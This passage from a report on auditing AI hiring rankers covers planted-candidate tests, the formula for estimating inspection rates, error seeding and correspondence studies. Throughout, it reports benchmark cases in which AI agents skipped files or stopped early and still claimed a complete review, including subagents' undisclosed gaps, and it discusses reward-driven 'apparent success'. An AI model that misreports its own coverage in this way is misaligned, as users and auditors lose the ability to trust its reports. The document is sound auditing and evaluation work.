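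People can't easily tell from the wording either. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told models to handle files in a certain way and asked nine people to judge from the replies alone whether the models had obeyed. In 15 of the sessions the model had done as instructed, and the majority verdict was wrong on all 15. Shin slightly overstates the problem in arguing from information theory that no reader, human or machine, can reliably tell from text whether a model obeyed. By the theorem Shin uses, a reader can't extract more information about the model's actions than the text contains, but a text can contain some. Language models given the same sessions judged 40% to 53% of them correctly, where guessing would give about 33%.

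### Defects read, unread and missed

Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and 1.8% of the others. In a planted-candidate audit, the first rate corresponds to the sensitivity when read, *s*. The second corresponds to the *lucky-hit rate*, *g*, which is the chance that a ranker treats a plant correctly without reading its decisive content. An auditor who knows both can use the hit rate to work out the share of plants that the ranker inspected.

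The lucky-hit rate is so low here because an agent can hardly describe a defect it hasn't seen. Lucky hits are more likely with a shortlist, especially if the ranker matches keywords.

The next table shows how often agents missed defects, according to what they said about their coverage.

| Agent's coverage and report | Defects missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 342 of 1,055 | 32.4% |
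| Skipped files and didn't mention it | 273 of 650 | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 | 58.2% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 | 76.8% |

Agents that made a false claim missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched everything. The claim itself didn't cause the misses. The mix of tasks also differs between the rows, which partly explains why the honest reports have the highest miss rate. Agents admitted gaps more often when vetting proofs, where the defects were hardest to detect. An honest report with many misses still does less harm, because the reader knows the rest still needs checking.

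The 32.4% in the top row has two main causes. The first is that agents touched files without reading them fully, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. The second is that agents missed defects they had read. To study the second cause, Smyth and colleagues asked a model to sign off a single faulty proof. When it approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct form without noting the change. It also said that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one without any. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof, though they can't rule out other causes.

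A ranker could make the same mistake with a pharmacist whose registration has ended, calling the applicant a "registered pharmacist" because nearly all pharmacists who apply are registered. A quotation check would help here, because if the auditor asks for the exact registration line and the ranker supplies one that isn't in the file, the auditor knows what went wrong.

### Four defects read and two reported

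In one security audit, GPT-5.6-terra opened 75 of the 100 files, and it read all four files with planted defects in full. It reported that the billing service kept full card numbers and stored partners' bank details unencrypted. It missed the other two defects, which were account-statement download links that never expire and password-reset links kept in a notification log. The report listed the areas the model had covered but didn't mention the 25 unopened files.

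The log shows that the agent had the evidence for all four defects, including the two it missed. It either failed to recognise those two as problems or lost track of them before it wrote the report, so opening the other 25 files would not have addressed either miss. A reader who saw only the report might wrongly infer that the agent had skipped half of the files, and one who saw only the number of opened files might wrongly blame the 25 it didn't open.

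The 25 unopened files are still a problem, since the agent couldn't have found a defect in any of them. The planted defects didn't expose this because all four happened to be in files it opened. If an agent opens 75 of 100 files and an auditor puts four defects in different files at random, all four will be in opened files 31% of the time. Similarly, a hiring agent might open 150 of 200 applications, including every planted one. An auditor couldn't tell from the plants it missed that it had skipped the other 50 people, but could identify them from the log.

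Claude Opus 5 failed differently in one of its release checks. It opened 175 of the 221 files but reported reading all of them, "not a sample". It found three of the four defects and missed the fourth because it was in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened. Its final score was still better than GPT-5.6-terra's.

### Dividing the files among subagents

Many agents can start *subagents*, copies of a model that each do part of the work and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested the effect of using subagents with six Claude and GPT models. They told the agent to give substantial parts of the review to subagents in 600 runs, and to do everything itself in another 600.

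| Result | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, on average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that left a file untouched | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among those runs | 80.7% | 93.8% |

With delegation, all six models touched more files, read more lines and reported more defects. Claude Opus 5 went from reporting 69.7% of defects to 95.7%. The share of all runs that ended in a misleading report also fell, from about 46% to 30%, because fewer runs were incomplete. But when a delegated review left a gap, the report almost never disclosed it.

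One plausible reason is that the main agent doesn't know what its subagents skipped. Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. A subagent that reads 15 of its 20 applications and returns a confident summary could therefore lead the main agent to report complete coverage.

Delegation also complicates the log because the programs store subagents' activity separately. Smyth and colleagues had to collect those records and merge them with the main agent's. An auditor who logs only the main agent will list applications as unread even when a subagent read them.

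### From file reviews to shortlists

None of these tasks asked for a ranking. Low line coverage is less worrying in a ranker, which can fairly reject some applicants after one line, than in a reviewer who has to read every file to find every defect. But the results show that agents can leave files unopened even when their context window has room for all of them, and that the final report is poor evidence of what they opened. The hospital's 200 applications total 180,000 tokens, about as much text as the larger OverclaimBench tasks. Agents read the smallest share of the lines in the two largest of those tasks.

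Shopping is closer to shortlisting because the agent has to choose among many acceptable options. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in online shops that steer them towards particular products. In each of its 50 failed runs on the hard version, GPT-5.6-Sol stopped on page 1 of 88 and bought a product that met the requirements, although there was a better one further down the results. Agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs.

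The percentages from OverclaimBench shouldn't be applied to other work. Smyth and colleagues made the folders large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler tasks didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the tasks mainly by running Claude Opus on them, which may have biased the results against Claude models. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in only around 2%. That figure excludes milder cases, and many of the sessions probably didn't require reading hundreds of files, so the two results are compatible.

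Software determined which files an agent had touched, but a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the reports claimed and which defects they identified. The researchers had the model make each judgement about coverage eight times, and it gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of the incomplete runs. This shows that the model is consistent, but not that its verdicts are correct. The agents may also have recognised the tasks as tests. If that made them more careful or more honest, the true rates are higher than the measured ones.

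Newer models may do better, but the evidence about them comes from tests that don't measure how many files a model opens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than its other recent models, because it more often follows instructions to assert something false.

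False reports of success were still common in benchmarks published in October and November 2026. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents handle cases on behalf of patients, 233 of 717 clear claims of completion (32%) came from runs that hadn't achieved everything required. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Kimi K3 failed 45 tasks. It ended 35 of them with a final report, and every report said the agent had verified all the requirements. *RUIBench* (2026) tested agents that control robots. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed runs and Codex in 70.9%, although the failure was often visible in the camera images.

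### Why agents stop early and report that they finished

Smyth and colleagues build on an account by Ryan Greenblatt, who described in April 2026 how agents oversell incomplete work and pursue "apparent success" rather than actual success. The proposed cause is that developers train agents by rewarding results that a grader approves of, and a grader who sees only a confident report can't tell whether the work is finished. On long, tedious tasks, claiming to have finished takes far less effort than doing the work. Admitting that the work is incomplete may even earn a lower reward.

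OpenAI attributed false claims by its older model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. But the three GPT-5.6 models, which came later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

Shin's experiments offer indirect support. Shin told six older models to read 50 files individually, but also gave them a tool that could handle the files in one batch. Without further emphasis on the instruction, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions, even though Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it all ten times. Models complied 97% of the time when told to record a reason for each decision. Shin attributes the difference to graders being able to see and reward written reasons, but not see how a model opened its files.

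This evidence is weaker than it looks because the tasks differ in more than what graders can see. Models that ignored the instruction may still have received the text of every file through the batch tool, so the experiment measures whether models followed the instruction, not whether they read the files. Mentioning a deadline raised compliance to between 30% and 100%, depending on the model, which suggests that ignoring the instruction is a habit that prompts can change. Shin's proof shows that rewarding text alone gives the same reward for doing the work as for merely reporting it. Shin claims this makes such gaps inevitable, but training favours the empty report only if it is also easier to produce.

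Another possibility is that training never rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were short enough for the model always to finish them, then doing the work and reporting it done always earned the same reward. The model may have learned to report the work done rather than to do it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Smyth and colleagues raise this possibility but have no evidence that favours it over rewarded false reports, and the two would look the same to an auditor. Testing them would require access to the training tasks, to see whether any false reports earned a reward.

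Most agents stop well before they have to. In BABA-Bench, agents ended 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs themselves, and only 219 runs reached the limit on actions. A limited budget would explain incomplete runs without assuming that agents have false goals, but it seems to account for only a minority of them. A limit during training could still matter, because studies that Smyth and colleagues cite found that agents trained on short tasks stop early even when they have room to continue.

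Agents may also lose track of what they have checked. In *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave search agents 215 questions whose answers had to meet at least three conditions. After each step, a second model recorded which conditions the agent had found evidence for. Tongyi DeepResearch, the best agent without help, still gave answers without evidence for at least one condition 52.1% of the time. In 19.1% of cases its answer was correct anyway, so scoring only the answers would not have revealed the missing evidence.

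Ko and colleagues then showed the agents the running record of conditions during the search. For an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, the share of answers with an unsupported condition fell from 76.3% to 49.8%, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%. Making the same agent search for longer reduced unsupported answers almost as much, to 52.9%, but raised accuracy only to 41.3%. So poor record-keeping seems to be part of the problem for that agent. It can't be the whole problem, because the same record barely helped Tongyi DeepResearch, whose share of unsupported answers fell only to 51.4%.

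Some causes lie outside the model's training. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy" and was ending its reasoning early. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. A hiring tool could start reading fewer applications after a similar update. Comparing reading logs from before and after the update would reveal the change, even if the shortlists looked as good as before.

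## Calculating how many candidates went unread

If there is no reading log, or the log doesn't show whether an application affected the ranking, the auditor has to infer the *inspection rate*, *r* (the share of plants that the ranker inspected), from the hits and misses.

### From hits to the inspection rate

A ranker can hit a strong plant in two ways. It can inspect the plant and judge it correctly, or it can shortlist the plant by luck without having read the decisive content. The hit rate is the sum of the two:

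$$h = r\,s + (1-r)\,g$$

Here *h* is the hit rate in the full-sized runs, *s* is the sensitivity when read (the hit rate on plants the ranker has inspected) and *g* is the lucky-hit rate (the hit rate on the rest). Solving for *r* gives

$$r = \frac{h-g}{s-g}$$

Suppose the hospital's auditor counts 77 hits in 100 runs, with *s* = 0.95 and *g* = 0.05. Then *r* = (0.77 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.80. In whole numbers, the ranker inspected 80 of the 100 plants and shortlisted 76 of those 80. It also shortlisted one of the 20 it didn't inspect. So of the 23 misses, 19 were plants it hadn't inspected and four were plants it had inspected but misjudged.

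Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that mark other models' answers. A model that sometimes passes wrong answers and fails right ones gives a misleading average, which the formula corrects if both error rates are known.

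### What the auditor knows without control runs

The hit rate alone doesn't show whether a ranker missed plants because it didn't inspect them or because it misjudged them. Without lucky hits, the formula would be *h* = *r* × *s*, and a hit rate of 0.77 could come from a ranker that inspects every plant and judges 77% of them correctly, or from one that inspects 77% and judges them all correctly. With *g* fixed at 0.05, the table shows what the same 77 hits imply for different values of *s*.

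| Sensitivity when read (*s*) | Inspection rate (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 0.77 | 1.00 |

Since *s* can't exceed 1, the auditor can conclude that the ranker inspected at least about 76% of the plants. But without control runs, the auditor can't rule out that the ranker inspected all of them and misjudged 23.

The lucky-hit rate, *g*, is harder to measure than *s*, because the auditor can't tell a ranker to judge an application without reading it. If a log exists, the auditor can count how often the ranker shortlisted plants whose decisive lines it never received. Without a log, the auditor can reasonably start with the rate for a random draw, which is ten places out of 200, or 0.05. A plant full of the advert's keywords would have a higher rate. The value of *g* makes little difference to *r* when the hit rate is high.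 In the hospital example, *r* would be 0.81 with no lucky hits and 0.76 with *g* = 0.20.

The formula works badly when *s* and *g* are close together. Here *s* − *g* equals *Youden's J*, a standard summary of how good a test is, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *J* is small. For example, in *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs written in code, one at a time, and judged whether each was correct. GPT-4.1 flagged 98% of the faulty designs but also 59% of the correct ones, so it would catch most planted faults even if they had no effect on its judgments. With *s* − *g* at only 0.39, an error of one percentage point in the hit rate would move *r* by about 2.5 points, compared with 1.1 in the hospital audit.

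Defective plants can be even worse for estimating the inspection rate. A random draw leaves them off the shortlist 95% of the time, so *g* is 0.95. If *s* is also 0.95, the formula divides by zero. The auditor therefore uses only strong plants.

### How precise the estimate is

Another 100 runs might produce 72 hits or 81. If the auditor treats *s* and *g* as known, the 95% margin of error on *r* is

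$$\frac{1.96}{s-g}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

where *n* is the number of runs. For 77 hits in 100 runs this comes to 0.09, so the interval is about 0.71 to 0.89. The ranker may have inspected as few as seven plants in ten or as many as nine.

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. The hospital's auditor would need about 336 runs, using about 60 million tokens of input, to estimate *r* to within 0.05.

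In practice, the auditor estimates *s* and *g* from a limited number of controls, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an interval that accounts for this and adjusts for small samples. If the auditor got *s* from 95 hits in 100 control runs and *g* from five lucky hits in another 100, the interval would be 0.69 to 0.90, hardly wider than before. With only 20 runs of each, giving 19 hits and one lucky hit, it would be 0.68 to 0.99, and the auditor could no longer rule out that the ranker inspected nearly everything.

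When *r* is 0.80, an error in *s* shifts the answer four times as much as an equal error in *g*, so most of the control runs should measure *s*. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten runs of each kind of control and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

### One average, three parts of the list

An inspection rate of 0.80 for the whole list doesn't mean that every applicant has an 80% chance of being read. The hit rate of 0.77 could be the average of 0.95 in the first third, 0.45 in the middle and 0.91 at the end. With the same *s* and *g*, these rates give very different estimates:

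| Part of the list | Hit rate | Inspection rate | Applications unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0 of 67 |
| Middle third | 0.45 | 0.44 | 37 of 67 |
| Last third | 0.91 | 0.96 | 3 of 67 |
| Whole list | 0.77 | 0.80 | 40 of 200 |

Nearly all the unread applications are in the middle of the list. An application there is more likely to be skipped than read, while one near the front is almost certain to be read. The auditor should therefore calculate *r* for each part of the list and report these values beside the overall figure.

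The estimates for each third of the list are less precise because they rest on fewer runs. The middle third had about 33 runs, which gives an interval of 0.26 to 0.63. This interval is wide but still far below the rates for the other two thirds. The overall figure is meaningful only if the auditor spread the plants evenly across the list.

### The formula on a real set of results

For example, agents in OverclaimBench, the set of file reviews with planted defects, reported 1,718 of 3,420 defects, a hit rate of 0.502. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* gives a reporting rate of *s* = 0.832 for defects that agents had read in full and *g* = 0.018 for those they hadn't. So *r* = (0.502 − 0.018)/(0.832 − 0.018), or about 0.6, meaning that agents read the full evidence for roughly six defects in ten.

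This illustrates the formula but doesn't test it. All three rates come from the same runs, so the result has to match the share in the logs.

An auditor without logs would have had to estimate *s* from control runs. In the researchers' own checks, a model that saw only the relevant files found every defect, which would set *s* to 1 and lower *r* to 0.49. The gap of about ten points comes from defects that agents read among hundreds of files but failed to report, although a model could report them when it had little else to read. If the other files caused those failures, the lower figure is the better estimate of how many defects the agents inspected, meaning that they read them and let them affect the result. The higher figure is the better estimate of how much text reached the agents.

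Pooling the defects also gives only a rough estimate, because some were much harder to detect than others. Suppose half the plants are easy, with *s* = 1.0, and half are hard, with *s* = 0.4. If the ranker reads 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, it has read 60% overall. Its hit rate is 0.90 on the easy plants and 0.12 on the hard ones, or 0.51 on average. Dividing that by the average sensitivity of 0.7 gives an inspection rate of 0.73, which is too high. Swapping the two reading rates gives an estimate of 0.47, which is too low. Calculating *r* separately for each plant and then averaging avoids the problem, provided each plant has enough runs.

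### When the ranker misses nothing

An audit in which every plant makes the shortlist is good news, but the true miss rate may still be above zero. If a ranker misses a share *m* of plants, the chance that it gets through *n* independent runs without a miss is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that 95% confidence leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 runs without a miss, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.9%. At that rate, almost ten candidates in a pool of 200 would go unread. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor needs 299 plants without a miss.

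*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons who have seen no complications from an operation divide three by the number of patients to estimate the upper 95% confidence limit on the complication rate. The approximation works for more than 30 cases. For an audit with no misses, it puts the upper limit on the miss rate at 5% after 60 runs and 1% after 300. The table shows the exact limits and how much they rise after a single miss.

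| Runs | Highest plausible miss rate, no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

An auditor who gets one miss and still wants a limit of 1% needs 473 runs in total. The limits hold only if the auditor fixed the number of runs in advance, rather than adding runs until the result looked good enough.

These limits also shouldn't be combined across bands. With ten hits out of ten in each of ten bands, the limit on the miss rate is 26% for any one band, but 3% for all 100 runs together. The miss rate over the whole list could only reach 26% if every band were at its limit at once. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* shows that combining several such limits for medical risks makes the overall estimate even more pessimistic.

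### Why a hundred runs may not be a hundred pieces of evidence

All these intervals assume that the runs are independent. Running one plant 299 times in the same place in the same pool wouldn't meet that assumption, because a ranker that gets it right once will probably get it right again. Mahmud asked three commercial models for five verdicts on each hardware design, at a setting that lets answers vary. For 93% to 94% of the designs, all five verdicts were the same, so the four repeats added almost no information.

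Those models judged one design at a time, so the repeats tested only their judgement. In an audit that moves the plant around the list, the ranker may read the plant in some runs but not others, even if its judgement of the plant stays the same. The repeats then provide more information, though usually less than the same number of different plants would.

Statisticians handle this with an *effective sample size*:

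$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

where *k* is the number of runs per plant and *ρ* measures how alike the results for one plant are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The hospital's audit uses five plants, with 20 runs each. If *ρ* were 0.3, the 100 runs would be worth about 15, and the interval for *r* would stretch from 0.56 to 1. If *ρ* were 1, the auditor would in effect have five results.

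The auditor can check for this problem by counting each plant's hits separately. Five plants with 15 or 16 hits each would fit independent runs. Counts of 20, 20, 20, 12 and 5 also add up to 77, but two of the plants would account for all 23 misses. In that case, the auditor should find out how those two differ from the others before estimating anything.

A more general remedy is to treat each plant as a unit. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for scientific papers. It uses Rogan and Gladen's formula to estimate how often comments from different reviewers were similar, with GPT-5.4 as an imperfect judge of similarity. To get the interval, the researchers drew 82 papers with replacement from the original 82, keeping each paper's comments together. They also drew new values for the judge's accuracy, applied the formula, and repeated all of this 10,000 times.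 An auditor can draw plants the same way. But with five plants there is little to draw from, so it would be better to write 20 plants and run each five times.

Results can also cluster in less obvious ways. OverclaimBench's 3,420 checks came from 1,140 runs and only 15 defects, so they amount to far fewer than 3,420 independent results. The company hosting the model also seemed to matter, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of defects on Baidu's servers and 42% on Novita's. A hundred runs through one host may therefore not predict the miss rate an employer would see through another.

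### From plants to real applicants

Suppose the auditor has read the whole pool and found 12 real applicants whom the hospital would want to interview. If the ranker inspects them at the same rate as the plants, 0.80, the expected number unread is 12 × 0.20 = 2.4. If it also reads or skips each one independently, the chance that it reads all 12 is 0.80¹², or about 7%. At the upper end of the interval for *r*, 0.89, the expected number unread is 1.3 and the chance of reading all 12 is 25%. At the lower end, 0.71, the figures are 3.5 and 2%.

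The 7% chance of reading all 12 applicants assumes that each is missed independently, an assumption the expected number unread doesn't need. For example, a ranker might read the whole list in 80% of runs and, in the rest, crash at the start and return ten names at random. The average number unread would still be 2.4, but the chance of reading all 12 would be 80%. The unread applicants may also be concentrated in one part of the list. With the uneven ranker in the earlier table, and four of the 12 applicants in each third, about 2.2 of the 2.4 would come from the middle third.

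### The lesson from error seeding

Estimating real omissions from planted ones also requires assuming that the ranker notices plants and real applicants equally easily. Software testers have argued about the same assumption since the 1970s. In 1972 Harlan Mills of IBM proposed *error seeding*, in which one person deliberately adds faults to a program and others test it without knowing where the faults are. Pfleeger (1998) explains in *Software Quality* that if the testers find 70 of 100 planted faults, they have probably also found about 70% of the real ones. So if they found 42 real faults, the program probably had 60, and 18 remain.

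A shortlist doesn't allow quite the same calculation. Testers can report any number of faults, but the ranker returns only ten names, so it must leave out at least two of the hospital's 12 strong applicants even if it reads them all. The auditor therefore has to count the strong applicants separately rather than infer their number from the shortlist.

The main objection to error seeding is that planted faults may not resemble real ones. Pfleeger points out that testers don't know what the real faults are like until they have found them. Past projects offer some guidance, but systems that look similar can turn out to be different. Hiring has the same problem, because an auditor can model plants on strong applicants from the last vacancy, but only on those somebody noticed.

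*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, explains that if some faults are hard for everyone to find, the testers find mostly easy ones, and the estimate covers only those. One remedy is to sort faults by difficulty and estimate each class separately. In the report's example, a program has 2,000 faults, 200 of them hard, and the tester finds none of the hard ones. That leaves no estimate for the hard class unless the auditor already knows its share of all faults. An auditor testing a ranker can also sort the plants by difficulty, using some pharmacists whose experience is obvious and others who describe it in unusual words, then calculate *r* for each group. But the results won't cover kinds of applicant that none of the plants resemble.

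Knight and Ammann (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Simple Methods for Seeding Program Errors*, tested the assumption that planted errors are about as hard to find as real ones. They took 17 programs that different people had written for the same task and made 408 versions, each with one planted error. They measured how long each version ran before it failed. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* summarises the results. Some planted errors and some real ones were very hard to find, which supports the view that the two groups are about equally hard to find overall. But errors of the same type varied widely in difficulty, so a handful of planted errors could easily be unrepresentative.

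### If plants are easier to notice

Recent tests on language models give more reason for concern. Mahmud compared real and planted faults in the same 42 hardware designs. The real faults were mistakes language models had made when writing the code, and each planted fault changed a single operator. Across 12 models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real faults and 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator stands out, while a real fault sits in code that a model wrote to look right. The reviewing models were given the whole design in both cases, so the difference reflects how well they recognised faults, not whether they opened the file. Still, a ranker that skims could favour conspicuous planted candidates for the same reason.

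*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports a far larger gap, but it is weaker evidence. The best model scored 0.847 out of a perfect 1 on planted bugs and 0.066 on bugs from real projects. Much of that gap probably comes from length, because the real changes had a median of 117 lines and the planted ones only five. The researchers also labelled the real bugs automatically, by treating whatever the developers had changed as the bug, and one of the researchers works for a company that sells code review.

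Planted items can look natural. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with more than five years of Python experience tried to tell bugs inserted by a language model from naturally occurring ones, and there was no evidence that they could do so reliably. However, two bugs can look equally natural and still differ in how easy they are to find.

The table shows how the hospital's answer changes if the ranker inspects 80% of plants but a different share of the 12 strong applicants.

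| Share of strong applicants inspected | Expected to go unread | Chance that all 12 are read |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2 | 28% |
| 80% (same as plants) | 2.4 | 7% |
| 70% | 3.6 | 1.4% |
| 60% | 4.8 | 0.2% |

The first row is also possible, because an auditor who strips the advert's keywords from a planted candidate may make it harder to notice than a real applicant who copied them.

If the ranker is an agent, a few logged runs can help show which row applies. The auditor counts how often the agent read the decisive lines of the plants and how often it read the corresponding lines of the 12 real applicants in the same parts of the list. If it read 80% of the plants' lines but only 70% of the real applicants', the auditor should expect 3.6 strong applicants to go unread, rather than the 2.4 calculated from the plants' rate.

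## Auditing a hiring system from outside with fictitious applicants

The methods so far need access that only the employer can give. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a campaign group can't choose a plant's place in the list, see the shortlist or read a log. They can only send an application and wait for a reply.

Social scientists have used employers' replies to job applications for decades to measure discrimination. In a *correspondence study*, researchers apply for real vacancies in the names of invented people. The applications match except for one feature, which the researchers assign at random, so a consistent difference in the replies must come from that feature. An auditor can adapt the method to test whether a hiring system reads every application, but this makes the replies harder to interpret.

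### What replies revealed about names

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job adverts in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most adverts received a pair of stronger résumés and a pair of weaker ones. Within each pair, the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one résumé and a distinctively white name to the other. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names.

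*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) used the method on a much larger scale. From 2019 to 2021, the researchers applied for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies, aiming for 125 vacancies at each company, each in a different county. Most vacancies received eight applications, sent in pairs a day or two apart. The companies contacted about 24% of the nearly 84,000 applicants within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. With up to 1,000 applications per company, the researchers could also compare companies, and they identified 23 that very probably discriminated against Black applicants.

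*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied this design to 14 language models. Each model compared 24,024 pairs of profiles, identical except for the name, with real job postings and answered yes or no on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 points, about the same gap as Kline and colleagues found among employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names by 0.37 to 3.01 points and four showed no clear preference.

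The models received one short profile at a time, so these results don't show whether they would read all 200 profiles in a pile. An effect of the name also shows only that the models read the name, which is usually at the top of the page.

A test of whether a ranker reads every file can still borrow random assignment, matched files and attention to realism from hiring audits. To make their applicants realistic, Bertrand and Mullainathan adapted real résumés from job sites. They used Boston résumés for Chicago vacancies and Chicago résumés for Boston ones, and replaced the schools and employers with local ones.

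### When silence looks like equal treatment

If an employer opens neither of two matched applications, both applicants hear nothing and the study records equal treatment. Bertrand and Mullainathan recorded equal treatment of the races for 88% of their adverts, but for 83% of all adverts nobody got a callback. Counting those adverts as equal treatment is reasonable when measuring discrimination, but they give almost no evidence about whether employers read the applications. The employer may have left them unread, read and rejected them, or already filled the job.

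Bertrand and Mullainathan suggested that some employers stop reading an application when they see a Black name, and so never reach the qualifications. Stronger résumés raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for white names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black names. This evidence is thin, because the two increases differ by 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so chance could explain the difference. When they used a statistical prediction of résumé quality instead of their own judgement, better résumés raised the callback rate for Black names from 5.37% to 8.60%, so at least some employers must have read past the name.

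Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2013), in *Attention Discrimination*, observed reading more directly by answering 274 Czech job adverts with emails that linked to a résumé on a website that recorded visits. 58% of employers opened the résumé. Employers opened 63.3% of résumés from applicants with majority-sounding names and 47.5% of those from applicants with Asian-sounding names. Roma-sounding names made no difference to opening, although those applicants got fewer invitations than majority applicants. In a later experiment by Bartoš and colleagues in Germany, mentioning recent unemployment in the email also made employers less likely to inspect the résumé.

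Some of the jobs may already have been filled, so an unopened link doesn't always mean that the employer passed over the applicant. In some firms an assistant prints every application, so a link may be opened even if the person deciding never reads the résumé.

A tracked link gives an outsider the closest thing to a record of what was read, but it doesn't suit most current hiring systems. Even in 2012, Bartoš and colleagues had to exclude 59% of adverts because the employers wanted a phone call or an online form. A ranker doesn't need to follow links in an uploaded PDF, and a security scanner may open every link without anyone reading the page.

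### Varying a qualification deep in the file

An auditor who sees only the replies can test whether applications are read in full by varying a decisive qualification and putting it where a skimming reader would miss it. An accounts assistant is easier to invent for this test than a hospital pharmacist, because employers can look up pharmacists in a public register.

Suppose the adverts require two years of payroll work. The auditor writes two versions of one résumé, with the same covering letter, summary and latest job. In version A, the middle job includes two years of calculating wages and tax for 140 staff. Version B replaces those lines with two years of checking invoices from 140 suppliers. Both versions mention sharing an office with the payroll team, so a filter that searches for "payroll" treats them alike.

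The auditor sends only one version, chosen at random, to each vacancy, because the two must never be in the same pool. This means the auditor can't compare two applicants for the same job. The auditor can partly make up for this by pairing similar vacancies at one large company, such as the same post in two towns, and sending version A to one and version B to the other.

Suppose the auditor applies for 400 vacancies, sending version A to 200 and version B to the other 200. Version A gets 48 invitations (24%) and version B gets 24 (12%). The difference is 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 19. Because the auditor assigned the versions at random, the payroll lines must have changed the outcome at some of the vacancies. The best estimate is that they changed it at 12% or more of the vacancies, and 5% is a cautious minimum.

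The true share of employers that read the lines could be far higher, because many may have read version A and preferred someone else. An outsider can't run the controls that would measure how often a reader of version A replies, so the formula for the inspection rate can't be used here.

The 24 replies to version B also help estimate how many employers invited applicants without relying on the payroll lines. If employers who relied on those lines never invited an applicant without the experience, and the others treated both versions alike, then about half of the invitations for version A came from employers who didn't rely on them. These employers may never have read the lines, or may have read them and decided that payroll could be learned on the job.

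| Invitations | What they show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly more for A than for B | Somebody or something read the lines at some vacancies, and they mattered | Whether it was the ranker or a person, and how many other files went unread |
| Similar for both, and well above zero | The lines rarely affected the decision | Whether employers missed the lines or didn't mind |
| Almost none for either | Nothing about reading | Whether the files were unread, rejected, too late or taken for fakes |

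Even a clear difference in replies may not come from the ranker. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, reports in *How are employers automating their recruitment processes* that employers tend to use automated tools early, before any direct human contact, for tasks such as scoring and ranking CVs. A ranker could ignore the decisive payroll lines and shortlist both versions, and a recruiter could then read the shortlist and drop B, so the replies would still differ.

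The auditor can't set an application's place in the list, but can randomise whether it goes out on the first day or the last. If version A gets more invitations than version B when sent early, but both get plenty and do equally well when sent late, employers probably read late applications less closely. If late applications get no invitations, the jobs may already have gone to earlier applicants.

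Such an audit takes many applications. An auditor who expects invitation rates of 24% and 12% needs about 160 vacancies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 10% and 5%, closer to those in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, the auditor needs about 435. The auditor also learns little about any one employer from results pooled across hundreds.

### Privacy International's test of two platforms

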